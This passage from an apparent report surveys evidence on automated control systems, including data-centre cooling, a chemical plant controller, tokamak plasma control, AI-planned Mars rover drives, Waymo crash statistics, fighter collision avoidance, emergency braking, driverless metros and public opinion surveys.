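Most of these mechanisms don't require a person to notice anything. They resemble runtime assurance, in which a simpler system limits what a complex one can do. Cooling suits this approach because conventional rules already worked, and a data centre could return to them, though it would use somewhat more energy.

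When the controller started, it used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and after nine months it used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. They also say that Google deliberately confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, so it might have saved more energy at greater risk.

The 30% saving is the developer's own figure, based on a comparison with past performance, so changes in equipment or in how staff ran the data centres could have contributed. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the fallbacks took over, which would be better evidence of reliability than the savings. In 2022 Luo and colleagues at DeepMind reported live experiments with a related controller at two other facilities, where it saved about 9% and 13%. The idea evidently works outside Google, but the 30% figure is a poor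 predictor of savings in another building. These figures don't measure how well such controllers perform in 2026.

### A distillation column in Japan

In a 35-day test with the chemical maker JSR, the Japanese company Yokogawa gave a learning controller more direct power over a plant (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller set the valves itself, a method called direct digital control, on a column that separated two substances with similar boiling points. Experienced operators had set these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage this part of the plant, especially when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature.

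It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from numerical rewards which ones give good results. Trial and error on a real column would have been dangerous, so the engineers trained it on a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then compared its decisions with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next they gave it live readings without letting it act, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these checks. The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and the staff had a plan in case the AI failed.

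The controller ran for 840 hours in January and February 2022. The companies say that the products met their specifications and that staff essentially only had to monitor it. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure shows only that the controller fails less than about once every 280 hours, or 12 days. A failure every 12 days would be far too often if one could cause an explosion, so the argument that the test was safe depended mostly on the interlocks and shutdown equipment.

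The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently, according to Yokogawa (2023). The same model had worked in summer and winter and after changes to the plant. It used 40% less steam than manual control had, though neither company explains how the comparison allowed for other differences between the two periods. A year without failure would only show that failures occur no more than about once every four months, but the trial is good evidence that the controller could handle ordinary changes in the weather.

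JSR's production manager said the industry was losing the experienced people who kept its plants safe. That is a good reason to automate the column, but it also raises Bainbridge's worry that later operators will lack manual skills. The companies' announcements don't mention regular practice in manual control.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A person could take over in the chemical plant, but a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion research, changes too quickly for that. Its magnets hold a plasma away from the walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. In 2022 Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. The paper describes a learned controller that set the voltages on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

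The researchers trained the controller in a simulator and then used it on the real machine without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the learned one, which held the plasma in several different shapes. In one experiment it briefly kept two plasmas in the vessel at once. Engineers normally design several controllers for this task, so replacing them with one program was an advance in flexibility.

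Each plasma in the Lausanne machine lasts only a few seconds, so little is lost when one fails and experiments are easy to repeat. But such short trials give little evidence about continuous operation. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work together on control of SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction. As of 2026, learned plasma control is still a research technique, because there are no commercial fusion power stations.

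### Language models at different distances from the motor

The controllers at Google, JSR and Lausanne were each trained for one narrow task. Engineers have since begun to use general models, trained on text and images, with physical equipment. Official guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions in industrial plants. In several recent trials, the model explained or planned while other software controlled the equipment.

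The language model with the least direct control over equipment only explains another program's plans. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists planning a lunar rover's route. A conventional program planned the route in a simulator. The language model could run that program under conditions the user chose and explain the result, but could not override it. In a test, 90.9% of its answers matched the planner's output. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have only about a 39% chance of getting ten accurate answers. A wrong explanation could still affect the rover if the scientists chose a route because of it.

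NASA reports that its Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, along routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. Human planners normally study images and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover finds its way between them.

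For these drives, Claude received orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples and marked the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables.

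NASA says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic says the rover's drivers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. The drivers were good safeguards in this case because they had information that the model lacked, enough time to use it and the authority to change the plan.

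Both drives succeeded, but with only two drives, the failure rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The drives also tested the model together with the simulation and the drivers, so they can't show what would have happened with an unedited plan. They are better evidence that a general model can do most of a specialist's planning work. Engineers estimated that the model would halve planning time, but nobody had yet measured this over many drives.

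Two other programs on Perseverance make each decision without waiting for approval from Earth, whereas people reviewed Claude's whole route in advance. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover's own navigation system, which maps the ground with stereo cameras and picks a safe path, has driven most of its journey. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a second program that schedules tasks on the spot to waste less time and energy. According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), this program has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10% since engineers installed it in late 2023.

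A language model can also replace the ordinary controller. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a language model proposed the power for two small heaters on a laboratory device. Other AI agents checked whether the proposal would give acceptable temperatures and whether the power was physically possible, and asked for another proposal if not. If no proposal passed after a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best action it had found. That rule is acceptable for heaters that use less than a watt, but on a reactor full of hot sugar, a designer would want the system to fall back to a safe action instead.

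The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) shows that work on using language models to control buildings is at an early stage, though the savings from Google's earlier controller make buildings seem a natural place to try them. One study of a hospital's heating and cooling found an energy saving of 1.9%, but only in simulation, and the model's output was inconsistent. The review classes this study and several others as suitable for research only. Language models are improving quickly, so poor performance in one of these studies may not predict how a newer model would do, but the newer model would still need its own trial on real equipment.

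### Failures outside the test

Simulations let researchers test a controller without risking a plant, but they can leave out the most important harm. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained to defend an industrial network from hackers. The program counts the data packets crossing the network, estimates how far an intruder has got, and can restart a computer that controls a water tank. In tests on a copy of a network, it did almost as well as a program given full information about the attacker's actions.

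It achieved this partly because it had a model of the attacker's behaviour, which the operators of a real plant would not have. The researchers also left operational safety for future work. An unnecessary restart interrupts the process, so the rate of harmful interventions, *g*, may matter as much as the share of attacks stopped. Whether a restart is harmless depends on what the tank is doing at the time, which a test that scores only network defence doesn't measure.

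Even a good trial on real patients can miss a fault that appears later, in a different product or after a change. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, whose maker also supplied the system in Brown's trial. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pumps could wrongly detect a blockage, sound an alarm and stop delivering insulin until the user responded. By 28 October the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

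Stopping the pump is a fail-safe against too much insulin, but it is also dangerous because a person with type 1 diabetes needs a continuous supply. The design relies on the user to restart the pump, and the user may be asleep. Night is also when Brown's patients gained most from automation. The recall does not show that automated delivery does more harm than good, because the announcement gives neither the number of people using the pumps nor the number of injuries they would have had with another treatment.

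## Safety records of automated systems in service

Systems in everyday service run for much longer than systems in trials, so their records can reveal rarer failures. But nobody assigns the users or the conditions at random, so researchers have to find people who do the same job without the machine and compare the two. Much of the argument over driverless cars is about whether that comparison is fair.

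### Three analyses of Waymo's cars

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. It now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it is the only company that publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver.

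*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must send to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

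The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published the first large independent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the same federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. Then they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

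Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Smart Cities Dive gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Because Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%, allowing for chance variation alone.

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. These percentages imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, that reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%.

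The two sets of results agree well in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco or Austin:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| All areas studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |

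Austin's result in the IIHS study is probably mostly noise. Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024, the last year of the study, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the sample was small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes reach the police. If the city's human drivers report few minor crashes, their recorded crash rate is lower than their true rate. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The two analyses also measure different outcomes, and a car could be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor damage.

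Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, despite some critics' worry that cautious automated cars brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Front-to-rear collisions still make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

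One company's safety record is weak evidence about another company's driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise, which has since closed, had a significantly higher one.

### How to build a human benchmark

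Waymo calculates a human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It then weights each district by how much its cars drive there. The method does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

A fair comparison of automated and human driving counts crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A company that reports every crash involving its own cars is counting crashed vehicles. Comparing its figure with human crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are, because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

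People also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction has a larger effect on the estimated number of injuries prevented. Waymo announced in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, a figure that assumes at least one injured person in each of the 841 crashes it estimated its cars had avoided. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 510 crashes, so 841 isn't a true minimum.

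Waymo's cars are newer than most, and new cars have better brakes and more safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that allows for this. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for the whole driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference. The study was not independent of Waymo, which worked on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

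Empty cars are a bigger problem for injury figures, because robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, while a human-driven car always contains somebody who can get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of automated cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Counting only automated cars with people in them raised the 28% to 44%, which removed about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo's best answer is its airbag figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

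The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce crashes. But a sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a Waymo can't expect an 82% lower risk. Nobody knows how much lower it would be, because there are no good figures for how many miles such people drive.

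Company authorship is less of a concern now that IIHS has reached a similar overall result, but IIHS still had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Jang gives a reason for caution about those descriptions. In that study, a language model read the companies' accounts and said which vehicle had hit the other. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, according to the recorded points of contact, but the model recognised only 7 of them from the text. The IIHS researchers read the accounts themselves and may have been misled less often. Even if they missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

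Waymo's software has also changed, as MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The IIHS data end in 2024, so the independent evidence covers versions that Waymo has since replaced. Waymo's own figures are more current, since its cars drove more than a third of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026.

### Whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people

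Waymo's mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths in crashes that a given driver did not cause. Counting this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

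The national death rate is a rough benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. It has also simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developer and cover only kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

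The severe-injury figures are better evidence. Most things that prevent severe injuries, such as lower speed and earlier braking, also prevent deaths, though a rare fault could be an exception. If Waymo reduces deaths by only 20%, driving the 5 billion miles in RAND's calculation would take about 24 years at 4 million miles a week. If the reduction is close to 95%, showing it would take much less time.

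### Dangerous events that are not crashes

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although the incidents behind the ban had injured nobody. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on 5 November. Another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which led to a collision.

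These incidents do not affect Waymo's published crash rates, which count only crashes on surface streets, but each put a car where road workers might be on foot. Eleven incursions without a collision are statistically consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per incursion. Human drivers enter work zones too, and without a count of how often they do, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars are worse. The state's concern was still reasonable, because Waymo had already tried to correct the problem in June, when it recalled 3,871 cars for driving into freeway construction zones.

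The two November recalls covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet, one for closed lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The cars evidently still have trouble with hand signals, which Cummings singled out in 2014. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with gates and utility poles.

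Unlike human drivers, all the cars in an automated fleet are prone to the same mistakes. If one person misreads a row of traffic cones, the next driver may not, but a fault in Waymo's software can cause the same error in any of its cities on the same day. The advantage is that a successful correction also reaches every car, whereas teaching one bad driver doesn't improve the others.

### What the remote staff do

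Waymo's cars can send requests for help to remote assistants. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer questions and make suggestions, which the car can reject. They can move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but according to Waymo they have never done so on US roads (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

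An assistant doesn't approve each action or watch each car. This arrangement helps when the software detects its own uncertainty, but gives little protection when it makes an error with high confidence. For example, nothing prompts a car to request help with a construction zone it hasn't recognised. The June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), listed "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one reason for the freeway incidents.

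A remote staff large enough to handle occasional, unrelated questions can also be too small when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

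Outside checks on this work have reached different conclusions. Waymo (2025) reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD visited its programme and found that it followed industry best practice. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies and criticised a "patchwork of safety practices" and a lack of transparency. Both could be right, since TÜV SÜD's finding covers only Waymo. Waymo's crash record reflects the cars and the remote staff together, so it can't show how safe the cars would be alone.

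### Fighters that pull up without the pilot

Some automated systems leave a person in control and act only to prevent an accident. The US Air Force has used one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. The Air Force has attributed about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

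The aircraft carries a digital terrain map. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. As long as this escape path clears the ground by a set margin, the pilot flies as usual. When the path is about to come within that margin, the computer takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. This is runtime assurance with a human pilot in place of the complex controller.

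The designers set three requirements in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, meaning that it must not endanger the aircraft. Second, it must not impede a pilot who is flying low or diving at a target on purpose. Third, it must avoid collisions. This order keeps *g*, the rate of harmful interventions, very low. It also keeps the system useful, because pilots can switch it off and would probably do so if it kept pulling them out of attack runs.

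Auto GCAS waits to take control until a pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have done so. Earlier systems gave only a warning, which a pilot could dismiss as false and an unconscious pilot could not hear. Waiting leaves the system little margin for error. It also can't save an aircraft that is already too slow or too low to recover, or one heading for an obstacle missing from the map.

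By the early 2020s the US Air Force credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. In 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft dived with its engine at full power. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover, but Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before the student could.

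Such saves are unusually convincing because the flight recording shows how close the aircraft came to the ground and whether the pilot was responding. There is no control group, and one or two of the conscious pilots might have pulled up at the last instant, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive could not have. The count of saves leaves out unnecessary interventions, so it measures the system's benefit but not all of its drawbacks.

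### Cars that brake for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour has about 1.1 seconds when it is 15 metres from a stationary vehicle. The system normally warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not.

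A car braking hard from 30 miles per hour stops in about 11 metres on a dry road. If the system starts braking only 8 metres from the car in front, the car still hits it, but at about 16 miles per hour and with less than a third of its original energy. Late braking can therefore prevent injuries even when it does not prevent the crash, so designers can let the system wait longer before overriding a driver who may be about to steer clear.

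In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that had collision warning, with or without automatic braking, with the same models that had neither. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often. Cars that warned and then braked did so 50% less often, and their rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 56%. Warning with automatic braking thus prevented almost twice as many of these crashes as warning alone. Buyers who chose the optional systems may have been more careful than other drivers, but that would not easily explain the difference between warning and braking.

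Later research has found similar benefits. A 2025 study by US carmakers and the government found a 46% reduction in rear-end crashes for models from 2015 to 2017 and a 52% reduction for models from 2021 to 2023. However, rear-end crashes make up only about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo, which has an interest in the comparison.

Automatic braking for pedestrians has worked less well. In 2022 Cicchino found that cars able to detect pedestrians hit them 27% less often overall, but found no benefit on unlit roads in the dark. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the overall figure probably overstates how many lives these early systems saved.

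When a false alarm makes a car brake hard, the car behind may hit it. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that some Hondas braked for no reason, including a few that alleged crashes with minor injuries. Uber had programmed the one-second delay into its Tempe test car because it feared the same problem. Emergency braking in an ordinary car backs up someone who is already driving, whereas the Uber operator had little to do but watch.

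### Driverless metros

Passengers have ridden trains without drivers for more than 40 years. Kobe in Japan opened an automated line in 1981, and Lille in France opened a driverless metro in 1983. Trains on London's Victoria line had driven themselves between stations since 1968, but an operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start. By 2018 the world had more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro. Paris converted its oldest line, which had run with drivers since 1900, to driverless trains.

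Automating a metro train is much easier than automating a car. The rails steer the train, so the computer controls only its speed, direction and doors. Tunnels, fences and viaducts keep other traffic away, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is there. The system mainly has to track where every train is and keep them far enough apart, and it doesn't need to recognise a cyclist or interpret a police officer's wave.

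An automated train system has two largely separate functions. One drives the train smoothly to the next station, and the other, automatic train protection, checks that the train can always stop before it reaches the train ahead. A train moving at 80 kilometres per hour that can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs about 250 metres to stop. If the train gets too close or too fast, the protection system applies the brakes, whatever the driving program has commanded. Engineers can keep this function simple enough to check very thoroughly, which would be much harder for software that has to interpret a city street.

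Stopping is also usually safe for a metro train. If a train loses contact with the control system, it stops, and the trains behind it stop too. But a car that stops in a freeway lane may get hit from behind, and the Waymo cars that waited at dark signals in San Francisco blocked other road users. Fire is the main exception on a metro because smoke can fill a tunnel, so operators generally try to bring a burning train to the next station before they evacuate it.

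People still supervise these lines from control rooms, and roving staff go out to trains that have broken down. Like Waymo's remote assistants, they mostly deal with problems after the train has stopped or sent a request for help, and they do not need to notice and correct a failure within seconds.

Driverless metros have had serious accidents, though few for the number of passengers they carry. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a train left a terminus in the wrong direction, injuring 14 people. The computer had commanded the train to change direction, but a broken wire kept the command from reaching the motors.

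Driverless and conventional metros are difficult to compare because the driverless lines tend to be newer. Platform doors prevent people from falling onto the track whether or not the train has a driver, so a low casualty rate can't be attributed to automation alone. Switching a faulty train to a human driver also doesn't necessarily make it safer. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee manually driving an empty train after a fault took it in the wrong direction. It collided with an automated train full of passengers, and more than 200 people were hurt.

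## Surveys of the public and of operators

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but most Americans still tell pollsters they would be afraid or uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Some may be rejecting a machine that has proved safe, while others may be sensibly cautious because only one company in the industry has published enough to judge. The answers depend a good deal on what pollsters asked and when.

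### The AAA series

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed Americans about self-driving cars since 2016. The surveys' best-known figure is the share of US drivers who would be afraid to ride in one.

| Survey | Afraid | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | No driverless taxis open to the public |
| December 2017 | 63% | Waymo announces tests with nobody in the driver's seat |
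| April 2018 | 73% | Uber's test car kills Elaine Herzberg in March |
| January 2019 | 71% | Waymo opens a small taxi service near Phoenix |
| January 2020 | About 60% | AAA changes its survey method |
| 2022 | 55% | Waymo has offered driverless rides since 2020 |
| January 2023 | 68% | Crashes involving driver-assistance features |
| January 2024 | 66% | A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco |
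| January 2025 | 61% | Driverless taxis operate in several major cities |

The early changes are too large to be chance. Fear fell by 15 points in 2017, and AAA (2017) gives a margin of error of 3 points for its January survey that year. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, links the reversal in spring 2018 to recent accidents, including Uber's. The timing is consistent with this, since AAA repeated its question within weeks of Herzberg's death. AAA (2019) found almost as much fear the following January, although Insurance Journal (2019) reports that Waymo had by then begun carrying hundreds of customers.

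The table's figures, which go from 78% to 61%, don't form a single trend, because AAA interviewed people by telephone until 2019 and then switched to a panel whose members mostly answer online. In January 2017, 19% of drivers would trust the car and 4% were unsure how they felt. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), 12% would trust the car and 28% were unsure, which leaves about 60% afraid. Since trust fell too, the drop in fear probably came from people who chose "unsure" online but would have told an interviewer that they were afraid. The description of the car also changed, from "self-driving" in AAA's 2017 summary to "fully self-driving" in 2019.

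AAA now treats only results from 2021 onwards as comparable, according to Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, then fell by 7 over the next two years. Each survey has a margin of error of just over 4 points, so two results have to differ by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise is well above that threshold, but the fall is only just above it. InsideEVs reports that 13% of drivers in 2025 would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 26% were unsure.

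Crashes only partly explain these changes. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, thought the 2023 rise might reflect crashes by drivers who had relied too heavily on assistance features. If so, misuse of those features had reduced confidence in driverless cars, which are a different product. That is plausible, since nearly one driver in ten thought it was already possible to buy a car that would drive while they slept. But fear did not rise after the October 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* puts it at 66% the following January.

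Fear of self-driving cars was reasonable in 2017, because no company had driven nearly enough driverless miles to show that its cars were safe. By 2025, Waymo's record made fear of its cars much harder to defend. But AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, and Cruise's early cars had crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers. A well-informed driver could have trusted Waymo's cars and still told AAA that they were afraid.

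### Seven years of the same questions

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has kept its survey wording fixed, which makes its results better evidence of a trend. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year. Each person first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains in charge. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. Level 4 cars need no driver in some conditions, and Level 5 cars need none anywhere.

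Over the seven years, drivers came to trust Level 2 automation more and Levels 4 and 5 less. They also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with the idea of fully automated trains. These results fit neither a general distrust of machines nor a general tendency to get used to them. Trains are easier to automate, and drivers may see them that way.

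The researchers also surveyed the same 316 drivers at the start and end of the period. Of those who first preferred Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, but Level 5 is the highest, so any change had to be downward. Counting all 316 drivers avoids that problem. About 35% moved to a lower level and 23% to a higher one, whereas careless answers alone should have produced roughly equal movement in both directions.

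More recent polls suggest that Americans may be warming to driverless cars. The share of US adults who were very or somewhat enthusiastic about them rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), from September, to 32% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), from May. Two polls eight months apart can't establish a trend, though, and people who are enthusiastic about the technology may not be willing to ride in it. Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, and Americans were not unusually nervous.

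### A person who can take over

The drivers' preference for Level 2 is awkward because that level depends most on a person noticing the machine's mistakes. Many people evidently find this reliance on a person reassuring. In AAA's 2020 survey, 72% said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take control when something went wrong, and 69% would feel safer with a human backup driver. Only 47% said the same about rigorous testing and inspections.

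A human backup driver did not prevent the fatal crash of Uber's self-driving car in Tempe, and a frightened passenger who grabs the wheel could cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Passengers who want control may be thinking of something like a button that makes the car pull over, which would be much less risky. Pollsters seldom ask which kind of control people want.

Riding in a driverless car doesn't seem to stop people wanting manual control. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in early 2026. Three in four wanted to be able to take over manually, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were about as likely to want this as those who had not.

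### Riders and non-riders

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a similar gap from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable. Pew's percentages are lower mainly because they leave out people who were "somewhat" comfortable. With them included, 23% of Pew's whole sample were comfortable, close to Batur and Pendyala's 25%.

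People who already feel comfortable are more likely to choose to ride, so greater comfort among riders doesn't establish that a ride wins people over, though companies tend to draw that conclusion. Batur and Pendyala's figures show how large this effect could be. About 7% of adults had ridden, and 72% of those riders were comfortable, so comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults and a fifth of all comfortable adults. By the same arithmetic, under 3% of the people who were not comfortable had ridden. If comfortable people were about eight times as likely to try a ride in the first place, that would explain the entire gap without anyone changing their mind.

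A ratio of eight is plausible. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. The younger adults and the people with graduate degrees were also more comfortable with the technology. Rides probably reassure some people, but these surveys can't show how many.

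Surveys are better when they ask the same people before and after a ride. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) describes a field test in which passengers rated the safety of autonomous driving before they got in. Even then, the passengers all agreed to take part. A stronger test would offer free rides to people chosen at random and later survey all of them, including those who declined.

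Comparing cities partly reduces the effect of individual choice, since few people move house to be near a robotaxi. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that acceptance grows when the cars arrive in people's own cities. But it may grow slowly. In Los Angeles County, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had used a driverless ride service, and most remained sceptical of its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

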